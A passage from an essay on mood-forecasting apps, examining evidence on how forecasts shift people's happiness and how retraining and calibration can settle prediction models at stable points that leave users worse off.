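Some objections remain even with consent. A user may consent while she is well but might want something else when she is ill, so she needs an easy way to withdraw her consent. An employee may not feel free to refuse a forecast her manager offers, which is a good reason for the workplace ban to make no exception for consent. Consent also doesn't settle who is responsible for a forecast that made a user's week worse, since she and everyone else may be unable to tell that it did.

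The argument about interpretation holds up best. The people who wore Howell and colleagues' shirt had agreed to do so, yet they rarely questioned what it showed. Agreeing to let a machine interpret one's feelings doesn't make its interpretation any easier to contradict. An app could ask the woman for her own forecast before showing her the app's, so that she would at least have an opinion to compare with it.

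## How much do forecasts change happiness, and in which direction?

Asking the woman for her own forecast first helps only if the app's forecast would otherwise sway her. The first three views also depend on how far forecasts move people. If the response slope b were zero, a forecast of 6 would satisfy all three, because it would come true, it would match her happiness on a day without a forecast, and no other forecast would make her happier.

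None of the studies below measured b directly. Some observed people's own forecasts without altering them, and others altered something other than a plain forecast of mood.

### People's own forecasts

In *Forecasting Feelings*, Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues (1997) had 30 people predict their moods at the start of each day and each week for two weeks. At the end of each day, they rated their mood and the day's hassles. Their predictions were reliably related to their moods but explained less than 10% of the variation in daily mood, and some people predicted much better than others. Mood was more likely to improve when people expected it to, even after allowing for hassles. Totterdell and colleagues suggest that predicting a mood may set off processes that regulate and improve it.

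Self-fulfilling forecasts would produce this pattern, but it could also appear if forecasts had no effect, because people know things about the day ahead. Suppose the woman's mood is 7 on days with a dinner planned and 5 on other days. Each morning she checks her diary and forecasts 6.5 if there is a dinner and 5.5 if there isn't. Her mood then rises two points for each one-point rise in her forecast, although only the dinners cheer her up. Adjusting for hassles accounts for some of the bad events but none of the dinners.

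Someone who feels unusually low also has good reason to expect improvement, since she knows she usually feels better. She will often be right, because very low moods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even the adjustment for hassles is questionable. Totterdell and colleagues found that current mood was more closely related to later hassles than to earlier ones. Mood may therefore affect which hassles people run into or notice. If so, an analysis that treats hassles only as a cause of mood would be partly wrong.

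The weakness of the relationship gives a rough idea of the effect's size. If forecasts explain under 10% of the variation in mood, the correlation between the two is below about 0.32. If forecasts also varied as much from day to day as moods did, mood would rise by less than a third of a point for each extra point of forecast. Some of that rise would come from foresight, such as knowing what is in the diary, which leaves less for b. But forecasts probably vary less than moods, and if they varied half as much, the limit would be about 0.63 of a point. These figures concern forecasts that people made for themselves, which may influence them more or less than a machine's.

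In *Biased Affective Forecasting*, Colombo, Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues (2020) asked 85 Spanish undergraduates how much positive and negative feeling they expected over the next two weeks, then prompted them three times a day to rate what they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students expected 50.2 for positive feeling and reported 55.6. For negative feeling, they expected 18.7 and reported 22.1.

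Forecasts of positive feeling averaged 5.0 on a ten-point scale, and the actual feeling averaged 5.6. These averages are consistent with higher forecasts either raising or lowering positive feeling, so a forecast that turns out too low isn't necessarily self-defeating.

| Response slope | Mood if nobody had made a forecast | Mood after a forecast of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
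| −0.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The gap could also come from differences between the questions. The students forecast their positive feelings on ten items, which in the standard questionnaire include "excited" and "proud", but reported what they felt on a single slider for positive emotions. A student who was quietly content for the whole two weeks could score low on the ten items but high on the slider.

Colombo and colleagues were more interested in differences between students. Those who overestimated their positive feelings scored higher on questionnaires about psychological wellbeing and resilience, and stress seemed to affect them less. Ten extra points of stress went with about 4.5 extra points of negative feeling for a student whose forecast was exactly right, and about 3.9 for one who had overestimated by 20 points. Colombo and colleagues propose that an optimistic forecast helps people cope.

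In Colombo and colleagues' study, the students' wellbeing scores were related to what they forecast but hardly at all to what they later felt. Optimists may simply give high answers both on forecasts and on questionnaires about their lives. Colombo and colleagues accept that their data are correlational and call for experiments. They also excluded anyone with moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, the people for whom clinicians most want forecasts.

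### The EmotiCal trial

The most relevant experiment on forecasts made by a machine is a three-week trial of EmotiCal ("emotional calendar"), an app built at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Hollis, Konrad and colleagues (2017) describe the app and the trial in *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?*

Users rated their mood from −3 to +3 at least twice a day and marked what had affected it, choosing from 14 triggers such as sleep, food, exercise and the company of a particular friend. After two weeks, the app began to forecast each user's mood for the next two days. It used an ARIMA model, which extrapolates from the recent values in a series and the model's own recent errors. The engineer who built the forecasts says on the project's page, *EmotiCal*, that he borrowed the method from econometrics because moods follow daily and weekly cycles. A separate regression estimated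 how much each trigger raised or lowered the user's mood.

The forecasts appeared at the right-hand end of a five-day graph. Above today and each of the next two days, the user could open a list of ten suggested activities. Five came from her own records, and Hollis and colleagues had picked the other five to suit her answers to a questionnaire about psychological needs. When she scheduled an activity, such as a bike ride, the forecast for that day went up.

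The estimated boosts ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 points. Hollis and colleagues adjusted the extreme estimates before users saw them, partly because they worried a tiny boost would suggest that activities did little for mood. To a small extent, they were choosing forecasts for their effect on users, as the second view recommends.

The trial randomised people to a forecasting group or a monitoring group, and 36 of them provided enough data to analyse. Both groups logged their moods for three weeks, but only the forecasting group saw the graph and the suggestions, and only in the third week. Hollis and colleagues separately recruited another 24 people, who were not randomised and only filled in surveys at the start and end.

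| | Average mood, weeks 1–2 | Average mood, week 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting group | 0.55 | 1.04 | +0.50 |
| Monitoring group | 0.84 | 0.79 | −0.06 |

The two changes differ by 0.56 points (p = 0.028), or about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. That would be a large benefit from one week with an app, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points on the original scale. The forecasting group also started lower, though the gap was small enough to be chance, so the two groups were only 0.25 points apart in the third week.

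The mood records improved, but the groups showed no difference (p = 0.64) on the PANAS, a questionnaire that asks how much people have felt each of 20 emotions over the past week. Hollis and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not detect very recent changes, and point out that it doesn't ask about happiness or sadness as such. The graph may instead have changed people's ratings more than their moods. One participant said that looking at it "made me try to be as positive as possible", which could describe a change in ratings or in mood.

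Even if moods did improve, the forecasts may not be the cause, because they came with advice. Hollis and colleagues cite a review of 17 trials, with 1,109 people, in which scheduling pleasant activities eased depression without any forecasts. The forecasting group didn't report significantly more activities aimed at improving their mood than the monitoring group did (p = 0.085), but they rated those activities as more successful (5.55 out of 7, against 4.46). They may have chosen better activities, or enjoyed them more because the graph had led them to expect a boost. Separating these explanations would require a study with one group given only the advice and another given only the forecasts.

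Hollis and colleagues also excluded 32 people for logging too little. These people averaged fewer than nine of the required 42 entries, so most had probably stopped before the app showed anyone a forecast. Gloomy forecasts are therefore unlikely to have made them quit, but the results describe only people diligent enough to keep logging.

The forecasts were not very accurate. They missed by 1.13 points on average, or about 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Users still rated their accuracy 4.95 out of 7, so people will apparently accept forecasts that are quite far off.

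Rating one's mood twice a day may also have effects, so the monitoring group may not show what happens without any intervention. Hollis and colleagues mention an earlier trial of MONARCA, an app for people with bipolar disorder. The 78 people who used its monitoring version showed no significant improvement and tended to have more depressive symptoms than the control group.

### Labels for a person's feelings

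Howell and colleagues' study of the colour-changing shirt had no comparison group, but *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports an experiment that compared three groups. Its 64 participants got feedback based on their skin conductance. The system presented the data to some as a sign of being "alert and engaged", to others as a sign of being "stressed", and to the rest without an interpretation.

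Participants' judgements of their own emotions moved towards the label. They described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had access to something about their emotions that they didn't. In a companion survey, many of the 188 respondents expected such systems to measure emotional experience objectively.

The experimenters chose the labels without regard to what participants were already feeling, so the design avoids the problem of the woman and her diary. But the labels described participants' present state rather than predicting tomorrow's, and the outcome was again self-reported. A person who calls herself stressed after seeing the word "stressed" may have become tense, or may have found a word for how she already felt.

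### Hope before the event and disappointment after it

A forecast can also affect mood in opposite directions at different times. The best evidence comes from the gambling experiments in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014). In the main experiment, 26 people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. If they chose the gamble, they waited six seconds for the result. Every two or three rounds, they rated how happy they were at that moment.

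Total winnings explained happiness poorly. A better account was this equation:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over the rounds j up to the current round t.

- CR is the certain amount, if the person took it.
- EV is the expected value of the gamble, if she took that instead. A 50% chance of £2 has an expected value of £1.
- RPE is the reward prediction error, the amount she won minus the expected value.
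- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older rounds count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five rounds ago had about 8% of the effect of a win just now.
- The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ state how much each of these matters, and w₀ is a constant.

All three weights were positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂. The two-way effect of expectation follows from this. While the person waits for the result, the gamble adds w₂ × EV to her happiness, so a higher expectation makes her happier. Once she learns that she has won an amount R, it adds

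w₂ × EV + w₃ × (R − EV) = w₃ × R − (w₃ − w₂) × EV

Because w₃ is larger than w₂, a higher expectation now makes her less happy with the same prize.

Rutledge and colleagues checked this with 21 more people, who did not see the results of half their gambles. Expectations raised happiness even when people never learned the result. When the analysis separated the choice from the result, a higher expected value raised happiness at the time of the choice and lowered it at the time of the result.

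The equation applies loosely to the woman's dinner. Suppose she would normally expect an evening worth 5, and it will be worth 5, but the app's forecast leads her to expect an 8 or a 2. With invented weights of 0.4 for w₂ and 0.7 for w₃, her happiness changes as follows, compared with expecting a 5.

| | Before dinner | Just after | One event later | Two events later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects an 8 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.55 | −0.33 |
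| She expects a 2 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.55 | +0.33 |

After the hopeful forecast, the losses from dinner onwards add up to about 2.3 points. If she rates her mood once before dinner, the forecast lowers her total by 1.1 points. If she has longer to look forward to dinner and rates her mood twice beforehand, her total rises slightly, as long as the anticipation doesn't fade. An app that collected ratings only after dinner would record a self-defeating forecast, and one that collected them only before dinner would record a self-fulfilling one. The value a developer measures for b therefore depends partly on when the app collects ratings.

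The main pattern has held up well. Rutledge and colleagues found it again in 22 more laboratory participants and in 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021) is a preregistered replication of the study. FORRT's online atlas of replications, under *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists it as successful and the original results as mostly confirmed. A later study of mood in depression and anxiety, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, again found a larger weight on prediction errors than on expectations in laboratory, online and clinical data.

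It is less certain which kind of surprise matters. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, people had to learn how likely each option was to win. Their happiness followed surprise about whether they won more closely than surprise about how much they won. When the odds were stable, a model based on surprise about winning explained 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for a model based on surprise about the amount.

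Applying these results to a mood forecast requires several large assumptions. The prizes were at most £3, the waits lasted seconds, and nobody told the participants how they were going to feel. A gamble pays the same whatever the player expects, whereas the woman may have a better dinner because she arrives in a good mood. With the weights above, if each extra point of expectation improved the dinner itself by more than about 0.43 points, the hopeful forecast would make her happier both before and after it.

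Psychologists disagree about how often expectations improve an experience in this way. According to decision affect theory, which Shepperd and McNulty discuss in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes* (2002), bad outcomes feel worse and good ones feel better when they are unexpected. That fits the gambling results. According to the affective expectation model, which *Effects of Affective Expectations on Affective Experience* sets out, feelings move towards an expectation if the person doesn't notice a discrepancy between the two, and away from it if she does. Someone who expects a film to be funny may laugh at mediocre jokes, but terrible jokes will seem worse to her than if she had expected nothing. The paper's two experiments, with 122 and 105 students, tested whether optimism affects this process, since optimists tend to overlook contradictions.

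If the model is right, no single slope describes how the woman's happiness responds to forecasts. On a day when she was heading for a 6, a forecast of 7 might lift her a little, while a forecast of 10 would be so obviously wrong by lunchtime that it made her feel worse. A developer who measured the effect of small exaggerations and then recommended large ones could be wrong about whether the large ones raise or lower her happiness.

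### Being told of a genetic risk

In *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) gave people a sham genetic test and told them, at random, that they did or did not carry a genetic risk of depression. Participants then filled in a standard questionnaire about their depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. The 141 who were told they carried the risk scored 13.91 on average, and the 143 who were told they did not scored 11.09, according to *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, a review of such studies by Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom (2025).

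Participants got the news after the two weeks were over, so it can't have changed how they felt during them. The 2.8 points must come from how people remembered or described that time. People told they had a genetic risk of high blood pressure reported fewer symptoms than those told they had a genetic risk of depression, so bad news in general doesn't explain the effect. A short video explaining that genes don't determine a person's future did not remove it.

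This is the clearest evidence that a statement about someone's mental health can change her answers about it without changing her mental health itself. The shift on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 63 is small, equivalent to a little under half a point out of ten. But if a mood app asked users each Sunday to look back over their week, its forecasts could shift their answers in the same way, and the forecasts would then look accurate to the developer.

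Other people's memories can be influenced in the same way. In *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020), participants read about a character with mild symptoms, then about another with more severe ones. Those told that the first character had a genetic predisposition to depression were more likely to misremember that character's symptoms as severe. A therapist who has seen a gloomy forecast might similarly remember the woman's last session as worse than it was.

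News of this kind can also affect how well people think they can manage their mood. In another sham-test experiment that Kaya and colleagues review, people told they carried the risk felt less able to manage future negative emotions than people told they didn't. A video did help in this experiment. Lower confidence could make someone less likely to ring a friend on a bad day, but the experiment had no follow-up to check this.

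Researchers can't keep up a deception like this for long, so the sham tests provide little evidence about lasting effects. Kaya and colleagues also describe a study of people who chose to learn their real result for a variant of a gene involved in transporting serotonin. Those with the supposedly high-risk version were more distressed than the others, and still were three months later. More recent work cited in the review suggests that the early evidence linking such genes to depression may have been a false positive. If so, the label that still troubled some participants after three months was close to random. However, the review doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups, and all the participants had wanted to know their result.

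### Sign and size in each channel

The strongest evidence is that people's reports of their happiness move towards what they have heard about themselves. This shift is small but large enough to mislead a developer, though of the ways a forecast can act, it matters least to how the woman actually feels. The expectation created by a hopeful forecast seems to raise happiness before an event and lower it afterwards, but the size of this effect outside the laboratory is unknown.

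The only estimate of how much people's own responses to forecasts change their happiness is EmotiCal's 0.9 points out of ten, which combines the effects of forecasts and advice. Whether such a change makes a forecast more or less accurate depends on which forecast is meant. A user who saw a neutral Monday, scheduled a bike ride and had a good day made the original forecast wrong and the updated one, which included the ride, right. None of these experiments sent forecasts to a therapist or a friend, so they don't show how other people's responses would affect the user's happiness.

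A cautious guess for the average slope is between 0 and 0.3, for a plain forecast that comes without advice and is not far from what would have happened anyway. The upper figure comes from Totterdell and colleagues' weak correlation, and the positive sign from the experiments with labels. With a slope of 0.2, a forecast two points too low would lower the woman's happiness by 0.4 points. Retraining would converge quickly at any slope in that range. But the average could include some people whom a gloomy forecast hurts badly and others whom it spurs into action. All these studies measured moods or symptoms over days, weeks or months, so we can't use them to estimate the effect of forecasting life satisfaction years ahead.

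### A trial that would settle it

To replace the guess with a measurement, a trial would have to randomise both whether users see a forecast and what value it has.

An experiment that randomises only whether users see a forecast could miss a large effect, because accurate forecasts leave users in the mood they would have been in anyway, whatever the value of b. If the experiment randomised only the forecast's value, every user would see a forecast, so researchers couldn't tell whether seeing one makes people worry.

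The app would therefore compute a forecast for every user every evening, and then pick one of four treatments at random:

- It hides the forecast.
- It shows the forecast unchanged.
- It shows the forecast raised by one point.
- It shows the forecast lowered by one point.

Half the difference in next-day mood between raised and lowered forecasts estimates b. The difference between unchanged and hidden forecasts gives the effect of seeing a forecast at all. Comparing raised and lowered forecasts separately with unchanged ones would test Fredrickson's worry that bad news has a stronger effect than good news.

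Such a trial is feasible. If ratings scatter by 1.7 points, as in Spathis and colleagues' data, an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.1 would require about 4,540 evenings, half of them with a raised or lowered forecast. That is 325 people for two weeks, roughly nine times as many as EmotiCal's 36. This calculation assumes that evenings are independent, which they would not be if Tuesday's forecast still affected Thursday's mood. Some users would need to keep the same treatment for a month to show whether effects build up, or fade as people stop believing the app. That part would need many more people, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

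A few additions would separate the channels. The app should give no advice and send the forecasts to nobody else, unless a further random draw decides who gets advice and whose therapist sees the forecast. Users should rate their mood before and after the main event of the day, to catch a reversal like the one in the gambling experiments. Some time after showing Tuesday evening's forecast, the app could ask users how they had felt on Tuesday morning. As in Lebowitz and Ahn's experiment, the forecast would have come too late to change the mood being reported, so any difference between the groups would show how much the forecast changes users' answers rather than their moods.

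Showing people altered forecasts is the difficult part of the trial. A one-point change is only about half of EmotiCal's average error, so users would not be much worse informed than they already are, but they would still be reading numbers the developer knew to be wrong. Telling them in advance that some forecasts are altered would be more honest, though it might make them trust all the forecasts less.

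The developer could avoid the problem by building two models that are equally accurate but often disagree, and choosing at random which one's forecast to show. When one model forecasts a 5 and the other a 7, half of those users would see the 5 and half the 7. The difference between the two groups' average moods the next day, divided by the two-point gap between the forecasts, would again estimate b, and every user would have seen a genuine forecast.

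## Can accurate forecasts keep people unhappy?

A developer who never runs such a trial can still retrain her app until its forecasts match her users' moods. Supporters of the first view would call that success, but supporters of the second view say the app may be correctly forecasting low moods when a higher forecast would also have come true and left everybody better off.

### Three forecasts that all come true

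Suppose any forecast of 4 or less leaves a group of users with an average mood of 3, perhaps because they cancel their plans. Between 4 and 6, each extra point in the forecast raises the average mood by two points, so a forecast of 6 produces a mood of 7. Forecasts above 6 also produce a mood of 7.

Forecasts of 3, 5 and 7 each produce the mood they predict, so all three are stable points, which retraining leaves unchanged. But a forecast that starts slightly off 5 moves further away, because the response slope there is 2 and each refit doubles the gap. The forecast ends at 3 or 7.

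| First forecast | After 1 refit | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Where the app ends up depends on its starting data. If the developer collects her first ratings from students in an exam week and the ratings average 4.5, the app ends at 3. If she collects them from the same students in a quieter week and the average is 5.5, it ends at 7. Chance alone could determine the result. If the true average is 5.1 and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the average of 100 independent ratings will fall below 5 more than a quarter of the time.

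Apart from ordinary scatter, the app's forecasts are accurate at both 3 and 7, so its accuracy score gives the developer no reason to prefer 7. The ratings gathered at 3 even make a forecast that would improve people's mood look wrong. Judged by those ratings, a forecast of 5.5 is 2.5 points too high. But if she showed people that forecast, their mood would be 6, and the forecast would be half a point too low.

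A better learning method wouldn't necessarily help. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Gabriele Farina and Perdomo (2026) study "no-regret" methods, whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that a developer who uses such a method, and then picks at random among all the versions it produced, gets a stable mixture of models however people respond, even if their responses have thresholds. But the proof doesn't establish which stable point the method reaches. Refitting on all past ratings instead of the latest batch is a no-regret method, and in this example it still goes from 4.5 to 3 and from 5.5 to 7.

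With a single forecast, the developer could in principle draw the whole response curve and choose the best crossing, but a real model has many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that once responses are too strong to guarantee that retraining converges, finding even one stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. They also warn against forcing retraining to converge by penalising large parameters more heavily, because this can remove the stable points worth having. In the example, a penalty that pulls forecasts towards zero, with one and a half times the weight of the squared error, leaves only one stable forecast, 1.2, at which people's mood is 3.

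### Inaccurate or unhappy

A stable forecast can have a larger error than another forecast would have had after people reacted to it, or it can leave people less happy than another forecast would have.

Accurate forecasts don't always make people happy, nor are the forecasts that make people happiest always accurate. The forecast of 3 has the smallest possible error but leaves people four points less happy. In the case from the second view where the average outcome always equals the forecast and outcomes vary more when the forecast is higher, a forecast of 10 is stable and has the happiest users but the largest error. The best-known negative results in this field concern a model's loss, so they apply to happiness only if the loss reflects happiness or if people's response to the forecast happens to link the two.

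### When the only stable point is the worst model

Having a single stable point doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Miller and colleagues prove that it can have the highest performative risk of any model. In their example the outcome is z = εθ, so it moves in proportion to the model's parameter θ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

The first term rewards the model for being large in the same direction as the outcome, and the second charges it for its size. Substituting εθ for z gives the performative risk:

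PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Retraining holds the outcome fixed while it looks for the best θ, and this multiplies θ by εβ/γ at each refit. If ε is below γ/β, the multiplier is below 1, and θ shrinks towards zero, the only stable point. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket in the formula for the risk is negative, so the risk is highest at exactly zero. In the range

γ/(2β) < ε < γ/β

retraining converges reliably to the worst model available.

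A larger θ increases the reward on the current outcome. It also increases the outcome itself, which adds the same amount of reward again. Retraining holds the outcome fixed, so it includes only half of this benefit, which explains the factor of two.

With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, a model with θ = 4 produces an outcome of 3 and a loss of −4. The best fit to those data is θ = 3, which appears to lower the loss to −4.5. But when the developer deploys the refitted model, the outcome falls to 2.25 and the loss rises to −2.25. Every later refit also appears to lower the loss but raises it once deployed.

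For these values, the loss equals half the squared error minus half the square of the outcome, so it is lower when the forecast is more accurate and when the outcome is further from zero. With squared error alone, the stable point in this example would be perfectly accurate.

But squared error can give the same result if each outcome is either good or bad. Suppose users have a 50% chance of a good week without a forecast, and each percentage point the forecast is above or below 50% moves that chance by 0.6 of a point in the same direction. The result then occurs when ε is between 0.5 and 1, and here ε is 0.6.

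| Forecast | Share of good weeks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.218 |
| 74% | 64% | 0.238 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |

If an app starts by forecasting a 90% chance of a good week, 74% of weeks turn out to be good. It is then retrained to forecast 74%, which lowers the share of good weeks to 64%, and both figures eventually settle at 50%. An app that starts at 10% also settles at 50%, but its users have more good weeks as it retrains. In both cases, the average error rises until the forecast reaches the stable point of 50%, but whether retraining helps or harms people depends on the initial forecast.

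### Passing every calibration check

More careful checking doesn't solve the problem. Perdomo proves that when outcomes are either good or bad, forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration checks are also stable. He then shows that this can be of little use in the case described under the first view, where people do one percentage point better than forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point worse if it is higher.

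Suppose the app shows half its users 50% and the other half 50.1%. Good weeks follow for 51% of the first group and 49.1% of the second. A calibration check takes each miss (outcome minus forecast), multiplies it by a weight that may depend on the forecast, and averages the results. Here the average is

0.005 × (weight at 50% − weight at 50.1%)

If the weight varies smoothly with the forecast, the two weights are almost equal, so the misses nearly cancel. The developer can bring the result as close to zero as she likes by moving the two forecasts closer together. The app therefore passes every check of this kind, even though it gives everybody nearly the same forecast.

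A check that treated 50% and 50.1% as separate groups could catch the misses, but it would need about 22,000 weeks of data from different users to have an 80% chance of doing so. Even then, the developer would learn only that her forecasts were off by a percentage point. She wouldn't learn that a forecast of 100% would have given 99% of people a good week, because she has never shown that forecast.

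Repairing the accuracy alone might not help people either, because in this case a forecast of 0% is as accurate as one of 100%.

### Withholding help from people with poor forecasts

A service can also keep people unhappy by acting on forecasts they never see. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients with the best predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they have worse survival. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit less from it. Those who lost the treatment die sooner, which widens the survival gap between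 the two groups and makes the model look better at telling them apart.

A counselling service could make the same mistake. Suppose half its clients have felt low only recently and half for years. With support, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second recover. Without it, 65% and 15% do. When the service runs short of staff, its manager decides to support only clients with at least a 50% predicted chance of recovery, assuming the others wouldn't benefit.

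| Who gets support | Recently low: recover | Low for years: recover | Overall | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Only the recently low | 70% | 15% | 42.5% | 0.78 |
| Only those low for years | 65% | 40% | 52.5% | 0.63 |

The manager's rule prevents one client in eight from recovering, and it sharply raises the model's area under the curve. The opposite rule frees the same number of hours and does a fifth of the harm, but it makes the model look slightly worse. The manager mistook a forecast of how well clients will do for a forecast of how much they would benefit from help.

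Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in the area under the curve can mean harm or benefit, depending on what the service did before. If everybody used to get support and now only those with good forecasts do, a rise means harm. If nobody used to get support, a rise means that people with good forecasts are doing even better. These rules hold only when there is one yes-or-no feature and the previous policy treated everyone alike. The evidence is also theoretical. The paper's simulations produced harmful models whose area under the curve rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects, but they used no patient records.

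Calibration initially does better here. The model predicted that 40% of long-term clients would recover, but only 15% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a service starts using it, then either the service changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference. A loss of calibration is therefore a sign that the model has had an effect, but it doesn't show whether that effect was good or bad.

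Retraining then removes the sign. The theorem covers a single deployment without retraining. If the service does retrain the model, the model learns to predict a 15% recovery rate for long-term clients, the service continues to turn them away, and 15% recover. The model is then calibrated again and stable.

If the service lowered its cutoff to a 30% chance of recovery, it would have two stable points. If the model predicts 40% for long-term clients, they get support and 40% recover. If it predicts 15%, they get no support and 15% recover. If the first model predicted 25% because it had been trained on too few cases, they would get no support, and the prediction would settle at 15% after one refit.

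Such a service may also miss later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of patients who need a machine to oxygenate their blood after a stem-cell transplant. If doctors exclude them because a model predicts that fewer than 10% will survive, nobody will notice when the technology becomes good enough to save more of them. For reasons like these, Fybish and Susnjak advise against "black-box" retraining when the stakes are high, even if the feedback seems weak.

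### How steep the response would have to be

Supporters of the first view can reasonably argue that people probably don't respond to mood forecasts strongly enough for most of this to happen. Between two stable points, mood has to rise by as much as the forecast does. In the opening example, mood and the forecast both rise from 3 to 7, so the average slope is 1, even though the curve is flat for half of that range. For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem similarly allows only one stable point when ε is below γ/β.

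The last section's guess for the slope of mood was between 0 and 0.3, which is well below 1 and also below 0.5, where the only stable forecast can become the least accurate. Miller and colleagues prove that below 0.5 the performative risk curves upwards everywhere if the response meets one further condition, which a straight-line effect on the chance of a good week does. A stable point inside the range of possible models then can't be the worst of them. If the response is weak, the stable point is also close to the best model, because Perdomo and colleagues' bound limits the distance between stable points and optima.

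Those theorems guarantee closeness to the most accurate forecast, which may not be the one that makes people happiest. But if mood responds only weakly to the forecast, changing the forecast can't make people much happier. With a slope of 0.3, if the app replaces an accurate forecast of 6 with a 10, mood rises by 1.2 points to 7.2, and the forecast is wrong by 2.8 points.

The defence is weaker over long periods. The studies behind the guess followed people for days or weeks, and repeating a forecast may affect mood more than showing it once. If each point of forecast moves mood by 0.3 points that day, and 70% of any change carries over to the next day, showing the same forecast every evening would eventually move mood by 0.3/(1 − 0.7), or one point per point of forecast. The 70% is invented, and no one has measured the real figure.

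The defence also doesn't cover services that use cutoffs, because a cutoff makes the outcome respond steeply to the forecast whatever people's psychology is like. When schools help students whose forecasts fall below a cutoff, the chance of graduating drops as the forecast rises past it. Farina and Perdomo report this pattern in Wisconsin public schools. Such a drop can leave the school without any stable forecast, but it doesn't create a second one. When a service helps people above the cutoff, the outcome jumps upwards as the forecast passes it, which is how the long-term clients came to have two stable forecasts.

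### Finding a better stable point from a bad one

An app that has settled at 3 makes accurate forecasts, passes its calibration checks and doesn't change when it is refitted. Even the trial proposed in the last section could mislead its developer. If she showed users forecasts of 2, 3 and 4, she would find a mood of 3 after each and conclude that forecasts have no effect on them. To discover that a mood of 7 was possible, she would have to show some users a forecast above 5, more than two points higher than they had been feeling.

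The record of the app's early months may be more useful. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that two consecutive refits are enough to work out the strength of the feedback if the response is a straight line. In the example, the forecast went from 4.5 to 4 and then to 3. The second step was twice the first, which implies a slope of 2. The forecast then stopped moving, which implies a slope of zero. A developer who had kept both slope estimates would know that the response was not a straight line and that it was steep just above the level where her app had settled. She would still have to rule out other causes, such as approaching exams. Once the forecast stops moving, new refits add nothing to this record. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) finds a related trade-off: systems that strongly influence their surroundings may undermine their own ability to predict them.

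Comparing clinics could also help. If clinics with similar patients use the same app, and its forecasts settle near 3 in some and near 7 in others, the starting data are a likely explanation. Randomly choosing each clinic's first forecast would make the comparison much more convincing, but it could cause forecasts at some clinics to settle near 3.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy. In one, the forecast changes the outcome. In the other, the client would not have recovered even without the forecast, which changes only how that outcome comes about. The counselling service's ordinary records look the same in both cases, so the exceptions are more informative. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for decisions that doctors made without a prediction, and for patients they treated despite a poor one. If 40%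 of long-term clients recovered when counsellors ignored the cutoff, that would suggest the forecast of 15% is accurate partly because counsellors usually follow it. But counsellors may make exceptions for the clients who seem most likely to recover, which would exaggerate the benefit of ignoring the cutoff.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial that gives only some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This would reveal the harm done by the counselling service's rule, since counsellors without the model would continue to support everybody. It would be less help to the app users whose forecast has settled at 3. If their mood would also have been 3 without any forecast, the trial would show that the app does no harm, but not that it could have left them at 7.

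## When a warning prevents the low mood it predicted

A service that turns people away because of a forecast of low mood can make the forecast come true. If it helps them instead and the help works, the forecast looks wrong. Many wellbeing forecasts are meant to prompt such help, so a developer who judges them by accuracy may drop the warnings that do the most good.

### A risk with no right number

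Suppose 100 people use an app that sends a clinic each person's risk of having a low week. Without help, 60% of them will have one, but an extra session would lower that to 30%. Only the clinic sees the figures, and it offers the session to anyone whose published risk is 50% or more.

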